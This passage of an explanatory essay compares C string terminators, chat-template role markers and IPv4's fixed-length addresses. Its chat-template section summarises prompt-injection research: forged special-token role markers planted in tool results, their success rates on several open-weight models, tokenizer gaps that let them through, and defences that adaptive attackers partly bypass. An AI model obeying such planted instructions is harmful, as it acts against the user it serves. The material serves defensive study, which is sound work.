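The terminator does cause some failures of its own. Programmers forget the extra byte, and a string that loses its zero exposes whatever follows it in memory. The certificate flaw was entirely about where a string ends, and no bounds check would have caught it. To check whether a string fits, a C programmer must first search for its end, which makes the check slower and easier to skip.

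No available count separates these failures from the rest. CIRCL lists 15,636 vulnerabilities as out-of-bounds writes, a category that covers any write outside a buffer, whether or not it involves a string. Missing bounds checks probably cause more of the harm, because they affect every kind of data. Kamp's own example of a disaster, `gets`, would have been just as dangerous with length-first strings.

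### Safer functions and other retrofits

The earliest retrofits kept the convention but were meant to make it harder to misuse. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, began to warn programmers who used the gets function, and the 2011 revision of the C standard removed it.

Replacing strcpy was harder. An older function, strncpy, accepts a limit on how many bytes to copy. Given "password" and a limit of eight, it prevents the overflow but copies only the eight letters, with no terminator to mark the end of the string. The OpenBSD project introduced strlcpy in 1998. With the same input, it stores "passwor" and a zero, and returns 8, the full length of the original, so the program can detect that the copy was cut short. The GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, did not adopt strlcpy until 2023.

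Other protections limit what an attacker can do once an overflow happens. Processors gained a setting that stops them from running the contents of a data area as instructions. Operating systems began to load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker can't easily tell where to redirect a program. Kamp counts these protections, along with the hours programmers spent checking warnings, among the costs of C strings, although the protections work against all kinds of overflow.

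Memory-safe languages go further by checking bounds automatically. Rust, designed for the same low-level work as C, stores a length with each string and stops a program that tries to read or write beyond the end of an array. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", which operating systems need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

### Recent figures

The largest body of evidence on switching languages comes from Google's Android. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, overflows and other misuse of memory had been the biggest source of Android vulnerabilities since its first release. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues for writing new code in safe languages instead of rewriting all the old code. This can work if most flaws are in recent code, because testing and use gradually expose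 the older ones.

Google counted 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), fewer than 50 in 2024. Over six years their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent, according to Google figures cited by the security company ThreatDown. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Because the count also fell by more than three quarters, the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

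Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares the two languages. Android's code in C and its extension C++ has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million, a buffer overflow in unsafe code that Google caught before release. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, since people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code contained another 50 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be only about a hundredth of the older code's.

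Google's developers also had to undo medium-sized and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and their code reviews took about 25 percent less time. A company can get these benefits in its own code without waiting for anyone else to switch, so changing languages is much easier than changing the operating system's interface.

Across the software industry, memory-safety flaws remain common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of weakness by how often they occur and how severe they are. MITRE, a US non-profit, also gives the number of flaws of each type that attackers are known to have used:

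| Weakness | Rank | Flaws known to have been exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 12 |
| Use after free (using memory after giving it up) | 7 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 8 | 3 |
| Copying without checking the size of the input | 11 | 0 |
| Overflow on the stack (memory for the current task) | 14 | 4 |
| Overflow on the heap (memory requested as needed) | 16 | 6 |

Together these account for 39 of the 123 exploited flaws on the list, though some flaws may be counted under more than one heading. Use after free, the type with the most exploited flaws, is unrelated to how strings end. Out-of-bounds writes fell from second place the year before, but the drop may partly reflect a change in classification, since stack and heap overflows, which are kinds of out-of-bounds write, were not ranked separately in the previous list.

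Cross-site scripting and SQL injection take the top two places. In both, a program passes on data containing characters that other software treats as commands, so they are also failures of in-band markers. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* covers 182 flaws that attackers have used. It ranks a similar weakness, operating-system command injection, first, and memory-safety weaknesses second, third and ninth.

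In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion about persistence. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the flaws in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. That figure covers injection and other weaknesses as well as memory safety. Help Net Security adds that removing memory-safety flaws often means rewriting large amounts of C and C++, which can take years and cost a lot, though AI tools that translate C into safer languages may lower the cost.

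A program rewritten in another language still runs on a system that uses C strings. A Rust program on Linux, for example, has to put a zero byte after a file's name before it can open the file. Rust's standard library has a separate type for such strings, and it returns an error if a program tries to create one from text that already contains a zero byte.

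## Chat templates: role markers in the same stream as the text

C needs only one in-band marker to end a string, but a chat template needs several to show where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. Developers have produced hundreds of different templates since 2023.

### A weather question as the model reads it

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the model can call a weather function. This example uses Harmony, a format OpenAI released in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains a similar conversation up to the tool call. The function's result comes from OpenAI's guide to the format, and the result's exact layout comes from *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render*, in the documentation for vllm-mlx, a program that runs such models.

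Every Harmony message begins with a start marker and a short header naming its author. A message marker separates the header from the text, and a closing marker follows the text.

The stream opens with a system message, under the header "system". This message identifies the model as ChatGPT and specifies the date, how much to reason and which channels the model can write on. The template supplies most of this. The programmer's own instructions, such as to use a friendly tone, go into a second message under the header "developer", along with a description of the weather function. The user's question comes third, under the header "user". An end marker closes each message.

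The template then adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It writes a channel marker and the word "analysis", which marks the message as private reasoning, then notes that it needs the weather function and closes the message. The header of its next message names the function and the "commentary" channel, and another marker labels the text as JSON, a common format for structured data. The text gives the location as Tokyo. The model ends the message with a call marker, and the surrounding software then stops the model and runs the function.

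The software adds the result, a temperature of 20 and sunshine, as another message. Its header lists the function as author and the assistant as recipient. The software then opens a new assistant message. This time the model writes on the "final" channel, which is meant for the user, and ends its answer with a return marker.

| Marker | Purpose | Times in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Opens a message | 7 |
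| Channel | Introduces the name of the channel | 4 |
| Constrain | Announces the data format of a tool call | 1 |
| Message | Ends the header and begins the text | 7 |
| End | Closes most messages | 5 |
| Call | Closes a tool call | 1 |
| Return | Closes the final answer | 1 |

The seven messages contain 26 special tokens. Everything else is ordinary text, including the role and channel names. In a sample reply in OpenAI's guide, the start marker is token 200006 and the word "assistant" is token 173781.

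### From transcripts to template files

Early chat formats looked like written transcripts, with a label such as "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. Some later models kept this style. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating training data, lists five different templates from five open-weight models. DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses plain transcript labels, Mistral-7B uses bracketed ones, and Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-Mini each use a different set of markers in angle brackets.

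The Qwen format is ChatML, which OpenAI documented in March 2023. According to *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI announced five months later that it would stop documenting changes to the format. By then ChatML was becoming the default for open-weight models. The last published version handled only text and did not fully support reasoning or tool calls. OpenAI added these features to its own models without publishing the details, so other developers had to devise their own versions.

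Hugging Face responded to the growing number of formats by encouraging developers to ship a template file with each model. The file is a small program that converts a standard list of messages into that model's format, so an application can send the same list to different models without separate code for each model's markers.

OpenAI published its Harmony guide on 5 August 2025. Harmony adds channels and a ranking of roles for when instructions conflict. Asimov's Addendum describes Harmony as very similar to the format of OpenAI's closed models, and reports that Anthropic and other leading developers did not disclose theirs. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to publish their templates, since people who run the models themselves need them. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all include templates with their open models.

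### The cost of a mismatch

Using the wrong template, or none, often lowers a model's scores by several percentage points. Asimov's Addendum cites a test in which Llama-2 scored 53.1 percent with its template and 46.3 percent without. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) studies ways of supplying a model with facts in advance. In its tests, using the chat format raised accuracy on questions about those facts from 59.2 to 65.2 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 56.0 to 61.5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. A small error, formatting the system and user messages separately, duplicated some of Llama's special tokens and lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points.

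The template doesn't always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions, using the same prompts with and without the chat template, and all six did better without it. Each prompt included one worked example before the question. This may have given the models enough of a pattern to continue without role markers, but the test doesn't show why the template hurt.

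The largest reported gap involves an AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the model scored 26 percent on the test's public leaderboard, which runs models through general-purpose software. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that servers for gpt-oss all converted Harmony into OpenAI's more common message format, which could lose information. When Mavrin wrote software that used Harmony directly, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4 percent, compared with the 60.7 percent OpenAI had published.

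The template probably accounts for only part of the 36-point gap. Mavrin also gave the model the tools it had apparently learned to use in training. In the leaderboard's logs, the larger model had called one such tool 860 times even though the software didn't provide it. Since Mavrin made both changes together and did not rerun the larger model, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Changing the format can also affect a model's behaviour in ways that an accuracy score doesn't capture. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that turning the template on or off changes how a model refers to itself, and that adjusting the model's internal activity directly can reproduce the change. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), further training on sentences without a template badly damaged several models' ability to follow instructions. Presenting every training sentence as a user's message avoided this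 damage. People who adapt an existing chat model therefore have a reason to keep its format.

Even a published format can be hard to follow. Within days of Harmony's release, users on Hugging Face found that OpenAI's guide, its software library and the template file supplied with gpt-oss disagreed. For instance, the guide allowed the model to write a message to the user before calling a tool, but the template file treated that text as private reasoning. A settings file also did not list the call marker as a stopping point, so the model kept writing after calling a tool.

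Another user noticed that the guide and the template used different markers to close earlier answers. An OpenAI engineer replied that the guide was wrong. The model ends a new answer with a return marker, but software should replace that marker with an end marker when feeding the conversation back to the model. vllm-mlx now bypasses the template file and uses OpenAI's library, partly to avoid differences between the file and the format the model learned.

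A template's layout can also affect what developers pay. Providers store their work on the beginning of a conversation and charge as little as a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Reuse requires every earlier token to stay the same. Harmony puts the setting for how much the model reasons in the system message, at the start of the conversation. If a developer changes that setting after 120,000 tokens, the model has to process the whole conversation again at full price. Asimov's Addendum found the same behaviour in two of OpenAI's closed models, which had no documentation warning developers about it.

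### The same characters, one token or six

Anyone can type the characters of a role marker into a message or put them on a web page. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the marker that starts a message is 12 characters long. The tokenizer can convert those characters into one special token or split them into six ordinary tokens, as it would any unfamiliar string. Both versions convert back into the same text, so someone reading a log of the conversation can't tell which one the model received.

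The tokenizer runs on the server, so the server's operator, not an attacker who has planted text in a tool result, controls whether characters that spell a special token become that token. But vLLM, widely used software for running models, converts them by default, even inside a tool result.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They used InjecAgent, a test in which a model working on a user's task reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the tool the attacker wants. They tested four families of open-weight models on 400 cases for each of two attack types, direct harm and data theft. All the planted instructions included forged role markers.

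Encoding a marker as ordinary text adds tokens, which alone might affect the result. The researchers therefore compared two versions of each case with the same text and number of tokens. One version encoded the forged markers as ordinary text. The other kept them as special tokens and split some ordinary words into extra pieces to match the token count.

| Model | Attack type | Success with special tokens (%) | Success with ordinary text (%) | Difference (points) |
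|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 |

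(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The encoding made a difference of 39 to 66 points on three of the families. The extra tokens changed success by less than 2 points in every comparison. But on Qwen3-8B, the text of the marker was nearly as effective as the special token. This model reasons before it acts, and when the researchers turned that off, the difference for direct harm grew from 8 to 50 points. It seems Qwen3-8B could tell from the text alone that a new message was supposed to have begun, but usually only when it could reason first.

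The differences were smaller on AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out whole tasks over several steps. Across 409 task-attack combinations, the special tokens raised the attackers' success rate by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on the larger Qwen3-32B. AgentDojo gives better evidence about working agents than a test of a single tool call, though both tests are simulations.

### How training gives a marker its authority

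A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors of the forged markers. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2 percent of cases with the original vectors, 96.1 percent with the vector of a different special token, and 58.4 percent with the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. The marker's influence therefore comes largely from a single learned vector.

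The researchers also compared three base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions in a conversation. They looked at the raw score a model gave the attacker's tool minus its score for the user's tool, and measured how much special tokens raised this difference compared with ordinary text:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
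|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Instruction tuning strengthened the effect in all three pairs, plausibly because special tokens appear in this training only where a message really begins or ends, so the model learns to rely on them. Training evidently gives the model a reason to act on the text that follows a role marker, although the markers may start out as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them, as structural delimiters with no meaning of their own. This training makes the template work, but it also makes forged markers more effective.

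### What the standard protection misses

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option to encode special tokens as ordinary text. This is useful for existing models because it doesn't require retraining. But it covers only tokens that are marked as special in the model's settings, and in many models the tool markers are listed as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. One likely reason is that software often strips special tokens from a reply, which would remove the markers it needs to find a tool call.

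Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizer and template they could load. These models used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the option missed markers for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss did not have this gap. In models with the gap, forged tool markers raised attack success by 9 to 20 points when they were encoded as special tokens. The audit did not measure how many operators rely on the option or how many attackers have exploited the gap.

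The researchers built an encoder that closes the gap by processing untrusted text separately and never producing a special token from it. In a small test of ordinary tasks without attacks, agents completed 69.0 percent with the protection and 64.9 percent without it. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the test could have missed a loss of several points.

The protection works much less well once attackers adapt to it. When the researchers simulated attackers who looked for alternatives to the blocked markers, the best attack's success rate was only 2 to 12 percentage points lower than without the defence. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 98 percent to 92. Encoding the markers as ordinary text is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops the simplest version of the attack, but an operator can't rely on it alone.

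Applications can also try to neutralize markers before the text reaches the server. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested an escaping function borrowed from web pages. The function rewrites angle brackets, which breaks up ChatML and Llama-3 markers but leaves transcript labels such as "Human:" unchanged. With GPT-4o mini, escaping cut one attack's success rate from 56 to 12 percent when the attack used Llama-3 markers. When the attack used transcript labels, it succeeded every time, with or without escaping.

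The model made a bigger difference than the escaping. In Rashidi's 5,760 trials on four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini usually followed a planted instruction to abandon their task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. Rashidi sent each prompt to a hosted service as a single user message, without control over the tokenizer, so we can't tell from these results how much the special tokens contributed. Zhan and colleagues tested only open-weight models that they ran themselves, and none were among the strongest models available by late 2026.

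### How firmly templates are locked in

Templates probably have some lock-in. Changing a model's format usually means more training. Developers who adapt a model tend to keep its template, and the 400 models in the audit averaged six per configuration. Other developers copy a format because tools already support it. Qwen3 still starts messages with ChatML's marker, years after OpenAI stopped documenting that format.

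But a chat template is used mostly by one family of models and the software that runs them. The developer can train the next model on a new format and ship a new template file with it. Old and new models can run on the same server, unlike trains of different gauges on the same track. OpenAI made such a change when it moved to Harmony, though the confusion on Hugging Face shows that switching still takes work.

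The list of messages that applications send looks harder to replace than the markers. According to Asimov's Addendum, the industry has largely settled on OpenAI's format for sending requests to models, and a former OpenAI employee said that a lot of code now depends on the idea of chat messages. Mavrin's experience with gpt-oss fits this, because the servers converted the new format to match the old interface.

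Asimov's Addendum also argues for a common template, citing the success of the Model Context Protocol, a shared way of connecting models to tools. A standard would make it easier to switch models and avoid many of the errors described above. It would also create lock-in that doesn't exist today, because a developer who found a flaw in the shared format could no longer fix it alone without breaking compatibility.

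Putting role markers in the same stream as the text is more entrenched than any particular set of markers. ChatML, Harmony and the transcript formats all do it. Researchers have proposed models that separate instructions from data internally, but adopting one would require changing the model and its training as well as writing a new template file.

### Where the comparison with C strings holds

Chat templates and C strings both put markers in the same stream as the text, and both can fail when two programs interpret the same characters differently, as certificate authorities and browsers did in 2009. A web page given to a chat model can contain ordinary characters that the server's tokenizer turns into the start of a message.

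A role marker can have a token number that the tokenizer never assigns to untrusted text, so real markers can be kept distinct from forged ones. C has no equivalent, because a zero byte is the same whether a programmer put it there as a terminator or it came from a user's file. An operator can set up a tokenizer this way on one server, whereas changing how an operating system reads file names would break existing programs.

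A reliable boundary is less useful to a language model than to a C program, though. A C function that looks for a zero always stops at the first one, but a chat model has only learned to treat its markers as boundaries, and it can also follow an instruction that has no markers. Zhan and colleagues found that planted instructions with role labels in plain words succeeded on Llama-3.1 in more than half of cases. Better encoding can prevent forged special tokens, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat a tool result as data.

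The operator also has to know which text is untrusted. According to Rashidi, applications commonly join their instructions and outside data into one string before sending it. The server then can't reliably separate the two, much as a C function given only a buffer's address can't determine the buffer's size.

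## IPv4: an address field that was too short

Another way to show where an item of data ends is to fix its length in advance. The Internet Protocol, the set of rules for moving data between networks, does this with addresses. A fixed-length address needs no end marker, so a stray character cannot cut it short, but it cannot be lengthened later.

A computer sends data over the internet in small units called packets. Each packet starts with a header containing the addresses of the machine that sent it (the source) and the machine it is going to (the destination). Routers, the machines that connect networks, read the destination address and pass the packet on until it arrives. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, IPv4, gives each address 32 bits. A bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses, about one for every two people alive today. People usually write an address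 as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 192.0.2.1.

### The choice of 32 bits

Vint Cerf chose 32-bit addresses while running the internet research programme at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, Cerf (2019) recalls that by about 1977 some engineers wanted 32 bits, some wanted 128, and others, notably Danny Cohen, wanted addresses of variable length. Programmers worried that variable lengths would slow processing, because a computer would have to work out where each field began. Cerf thought 128 bits was excessive and didn't want another round of implementing and testing a new packet format.

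Braden, who was present, recalls in *IPv10* (2016) that Jon Postel and Cohen both argued for variable-length addresses. He says Cerf feared that the Defense Department would reject a protocol that was too hard to program. In a mailing-list thread, *Variable length internet addresses in TCP/IP* (2012), Braden also mentions competition from OSI, a rival set of protocols that adopted variable-length addresses.

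Jack Haverty, who argued for fixed-length addresses, explains in *IPv4 address size debate* (2009) that computers were slow and expensive, and that the early programmers treated the network as one more device to attach to them. They wanted the hardware to put each part of an incoming packet straight into the right place in memory. The header also had room for optional fields, and Haverty recalls that these were supposed to provide more bytes if any field proved too small, which was "a way to stop the debate". But options make the header's length variable, so using them to extend addresses would have brought back the extra processing that the fixed length was meant to avoid.

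These accounts date from at least three decades after the event, and they conflict. Haverty doesn't recall any significant discussion of variable-length addresses, but at a 2008 panel, transcribed in *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, Cerf described a year-long battle. He said 4.3 billion addresses were plenty for an experiment, since even the Defense Department couldn't afford that many machines for a test. He had expected to design a production version if the experiment worked, but "it just escaped" and people began to use it, and "we sort of neglected that step" (Cerf 2009).

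Unlike the designers of C strings, Cerf heard the case for a more flexible design before deciding. Chiappa (2009) thinks the best choice would have been a compromise, a packet format that allowed variable-length addresses even if every address was 32 bits at first. This would have been a small precaution, but it might not have worked, because programmers who only ever met one length would probably have written software that assumed it. Partridge (2009) adds that variable lengths were still difficult for routers and other equipment that handles large volumes of data, so router makers would have had a strong reason to build the usual length into their hardware.

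### Why nobody could simply widen the field

In an IPv4 header, the source address occupies bytes 13 to 16 and the destination address bytes 17 to 20. If an engineer doubled both to eight bytes, the source would fill bytes 13 to 20, and an older router would read its second half as the destination. To prevent this, every header begins with a version number, and a machine that doesn't recognise the version discards the packet instead of sending it to the wrong place.

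By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and forecasts showed one heavily used class of address blocks running out in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, delayed the shortage by allowing blocks of more varied sizes. In 1994 it chose a successor to IPv4, called IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. Nobody could order the whole internet to switch, the way ARPA had ordered its own network onto the Internet Protocol in 1983.

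A machine that has only an IPv4 address can't exchange packets directly with one that has only an IPv6 address. Bernstein, an early critic, pointed out that someone who bought an IPv6 address and used it alone couldn't reach CNN's servers. *How We Measure* (Huston, 2025) describes the resulting plan, in which every computer and network would first run both protocols, known as dual stack, and could drop IPv4 once all of them had done so. Until then, a network that adopts IPv6 has to pay for running both and still needs IPv4 addresses.

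This gave everyone a reason to wait. In *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024), Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, traced the delay. Application developers had no reason to support IPv6 if operating systems didn't, and internet providers had no reason to offer it if no applications used it. Operating-system makers moved first, which left IPv6 machines scattered across an IPv4 network. Two automatic methods of carrying IPv6 packets inside IPv4 packets were unreliable, with connections failing 20 to 30 percent of the time for 6to4 and about 40 percent for Teredo, and people partly blamed IPv6 itself.

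Engineers still argue about whether a better design would have avoided this. Brian Carpenter, quoted in Goodfellow's *IPv8* (2026), says that any address longer than 32 bits would have caused the same coexistence problems. Levine (2026) agrees but thinks some details of IPv6 made them worse. For instance, DHCP, the usual system for assigning addresses automatically, had no IPv6 version until 2003. In *Variable length internet addresses in TCP/IP*, Martin (2012) argued that a backward-compatible scheme would have kept one internet with one set of routes, and that providers could have started with their own internal equipment.

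Carpenter is right about the basic obstacle. A machine that has room for only a 32-bit address cannot reply to a longer one, so something between the two machines has to translate. Martin's scheme would also have needed translation, though it might have made the switch easier for early adopters.

### How many devices share one address

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public address. It relies on port numbers, 16-bit numbers in each packet that identify which of a computer's connections the data belongs to.

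Suppose a laptop and a phone share a home router whose public address is 203.0.113.5. The router gives each device a private address, which other homes can use too because it never appears on the public internet. When the laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the private source address and port with its own address and an unused port, then records the change. It does the same for the phone. If both devices happen to have chosen port 50000, the router's table might look like this:

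| Device | Private address and port | Public address and port |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 192.168.1.10, port 50000 | 203.0.113.5, port 40001 |
| Phone | 192.168.1.11, port 50000 | 203.0.113.5, port 40002 |

The website receives only the public address and replies to port 40001. The router finds that port in its table, restores the laptop's private address and port, and delivers the reply.

There are 65,536 port numbers, so if each device kept 100 connections open, one address could serve about 650 devices. Internet providers now add a second, larger translator, called carrier-grade NAT, which can put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. Many websites can also share a single server address, because a browser names the site it is requesting when it sets up an encrypted connection.

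In 2024 Huston estimated that there were about 20 billion connected devices and about 3 billion IPv4 addresses in use on the public internet, or roughly seven devices per address. A company could install NAT without waiting for anyone else, whereas the benefit of IPv6 depended on other networks and websites adopting it. The shortage therefore never became severe enough to force a change. The market price of an IPv4 address rose quickly in 2021, then fell back to between $30 and $40, which Huston took as evidence that supply was meeting demand. IPv6 adoption also eases the shortage, because devices that have both protocols generally prefer IPv6. Each network that adopts it needs fewer IPv4 addresses, which reduces the pressure on the remaining networks.

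With NAT, a machine outside the home can't start a connection to the laptop, because the router's table has no entry showing where to send the packets. Calls and games that connect two homes directly therefore need extra software or a server in the middle. The IETF resisted standardising NAT for fear of legitimising it, so manufacturers built translators that behave differently from one another, and application developers have to detect which kind they are dealing with.

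### How widely people use IPv6

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that Google's measure of IPv6 use passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent. The average of four sources (Google, Facebook, Cloudflare and APNIC) was 43 percent, and APNIC's figure was 42 percent in April.

Google measures the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. APNIC places 25 to 30 million online ads a day, each with a script that tries to fetch an item available only over IPv6, and weights each country's result by its number of internet users. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) suggests that this weighting explains most of the gap between the two measurements, since they broadly agree on individual countries. Jordi Palet noted in a comment on the article that Google's figures leave out China.

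China's official figures are much higher for users than for traffic. In December 2025, 77.38 percent of Chinese internet users were active on IPv6, but it carried only 34.55 percent of the country's traffic in June 2026, according to Gong (2026) in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, from the state news agency Xinhua. Adoption elsewhere varies widely. Ford gives 73 percent for France, 72 for India, 10 for Spain and 4 for Egypt. Brazil reached 60 percent on 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

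IPv6 still carries only a small share of the traffic at exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2026), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, contrast Google's 50 percent with 8 percent at the Amsterdam exchange. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, found about 10 percent at Seattle and attributed Google's figure to people watching YouTube. But exchange traffic probably understates IPv6 use, because large companies that support IPv6 keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks, so a video can cross an exchange once and reach thousands of viewers.

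Websites are a larger obstacle than these user figures suggest. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann tried to load the 100,000 most popular sites and succeeded with about 82,000. Of those, 58 percent supported only IPv4, and another 30 percent supported IPv6 but relied on an outside component, such as another company's script, that did not. Only 12 percent worked fully without IPv4. Upgrading the 500 most important of these outside components would fix about 6,000 sites.

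They also found that adoption depends heavily on who has to act. Amazon added IPv6 to two services in 2016. On CloudFront, which delivers web content, Amazon turned it on automatically, and 71 percent is ready for IPv6. On its storage service S3, customers have to change the web addresses they use, and the figure is 0.4 percent. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* likewise credits large providers for IPv6 now being available on over half of the website hosts it covers.

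### Has IPv6 failed?

Huston criticizes IPv6 for being incompatible with IPv4 and giving its adopters almost nothing in return. It is no faster or more secure, and its main benefit was protection against a future address shortage, a risk that businesses tend to give little weight to. Extending the trend from 2020 to 2024 in a straight line, Huston estimated that the transition would finish in late 2045, but also questioned whether it needs to. People now find services by name, and large companies deliver most content from servers close to the user, so a permanent address for every device matters less than it did in the 1980s.

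APNIC's 2026 article disputes that IPv6 has failed. Providers that had already paid for IPv4 equipment sensibly kept using it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, could save money by building on IPv6. The article also disputes that IPv4 works fine, because modern IPv4 networks depend on layers of translation that take money and effort to run. *Commentary on IPv6 slowdowns*, Döring's reply to Huston, weighs the arguments and advises networks to adopt IPv6.

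IPv6 has succeeded as extra capacity, working at scale for close to half of the world's users, but it has not yet replaced IPv4. Huston's argument about names is convincing for websites and streaming, but less so for devices that need to contact each other directly. One reader objected that the internet was supposed to let any two machines communicate without a large company in between, and Huston partly sympathised. Trøan, who chaired the IETF's IPv6 working group from 2012 to 2024, has asked whether a 30-year transition is a failure and concluded that any new protocol must offer immediate benefits and be easy to move to.

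### Forged source addresses

Some of IPv4's security problems are unrelated to the length of its addresses. The sending machine writes the source address into each packet, and routers need only the destination address to deliver the packet, so a sender can put in someone else's address. IPv6, which has longer addresses, has the same weakness.

Attackers can flood a victim with traffic by forging the victim's address on small requests to public servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. One common type of attack uses DNS, which looks up website addresses. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from such floods, reported that these DNS attacks rose by 215 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks through another service, CLDAP, fell by 99.5 percent, so attackers may largely have switched methods.

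A network can stop its own users from forging addresses by checking outgoing packets and dropping any whose source address doesn't belong to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, measured this filtering in January 2026:

| Outgoing filtering | IPv4 networks (2,648 tested) | IPv6 networks (481 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| In every test | 11.0% | 80.5% |
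| In some tests | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| In no test | 85.8% | 12.9% |

The difference between the protocols is probably much smaller than it looks. For IPv4, the researchers could also test networks remotely through misconfigured equipment inside them. One such method can find only networks that don't filter, because a network that blocks the forged packet looks the same as one without the faulty equipment. The IPv6 figures come entirely from people who ran a test program inside their own network, and these people may be more likely to use well-run networks. The true filtering rate for IPv4 is therefore likely above 11 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

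Networks can also check incoming packets for source addresses that falsely appear to be from inside the network. Of about 38,000 IPv4 networks, only 3.9 percent did so in every test, though 29.6 percent did in some. This filter protects the network that installs it, whereas filtering outgoing packets mainly protects other networks, so a network has less reason to do it. A voluntary scheme called MANRS recommends filtering, but only 1.6 percent of networks take part, and not all of them follow the advice. Measuring the problem also depends on volunteers, and funding has lapsed for the best-known volunteer testing project, CAIDA's *Spoofer*.

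### Many users behind one address

The trouble with shared addresses comes from the shortage. Websites often respond to abuse by blocking an address or limiting its requests, assuming it belongs to one user or household. With carrier-grade NAT, this can affect thousands of people who have done nothing wrong and may not know they share an address.

In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed compared shared and unshared addresses in Cloudflare's traffic. Cloudflare's customers limited requests from addresses shared through carrier-grade NAT three times as often as requests from other addresses, even though automated traffic made up, on average, only 7 percent of requests from the shared addresses and 13.1 percent from the others. The burden falls most heavily on places that came online late, after organisations in North America and Europe had received the largest blocks of addresses.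 African providers rely more on carrier-grade NAT and appear to put more customers behind each address.

Address sharing also makes it harder to trace an attack or a crime. A website's log might show that a request came from 203.0.113.5, but if a provider has put 1,000 customers behind that address, the address alone doesn't show which of them sent it. To find the right one, investigators also need the port number and the exact time, and the provider must have kept its translation records.

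## Tokenizers: a vocabulary fixed before training

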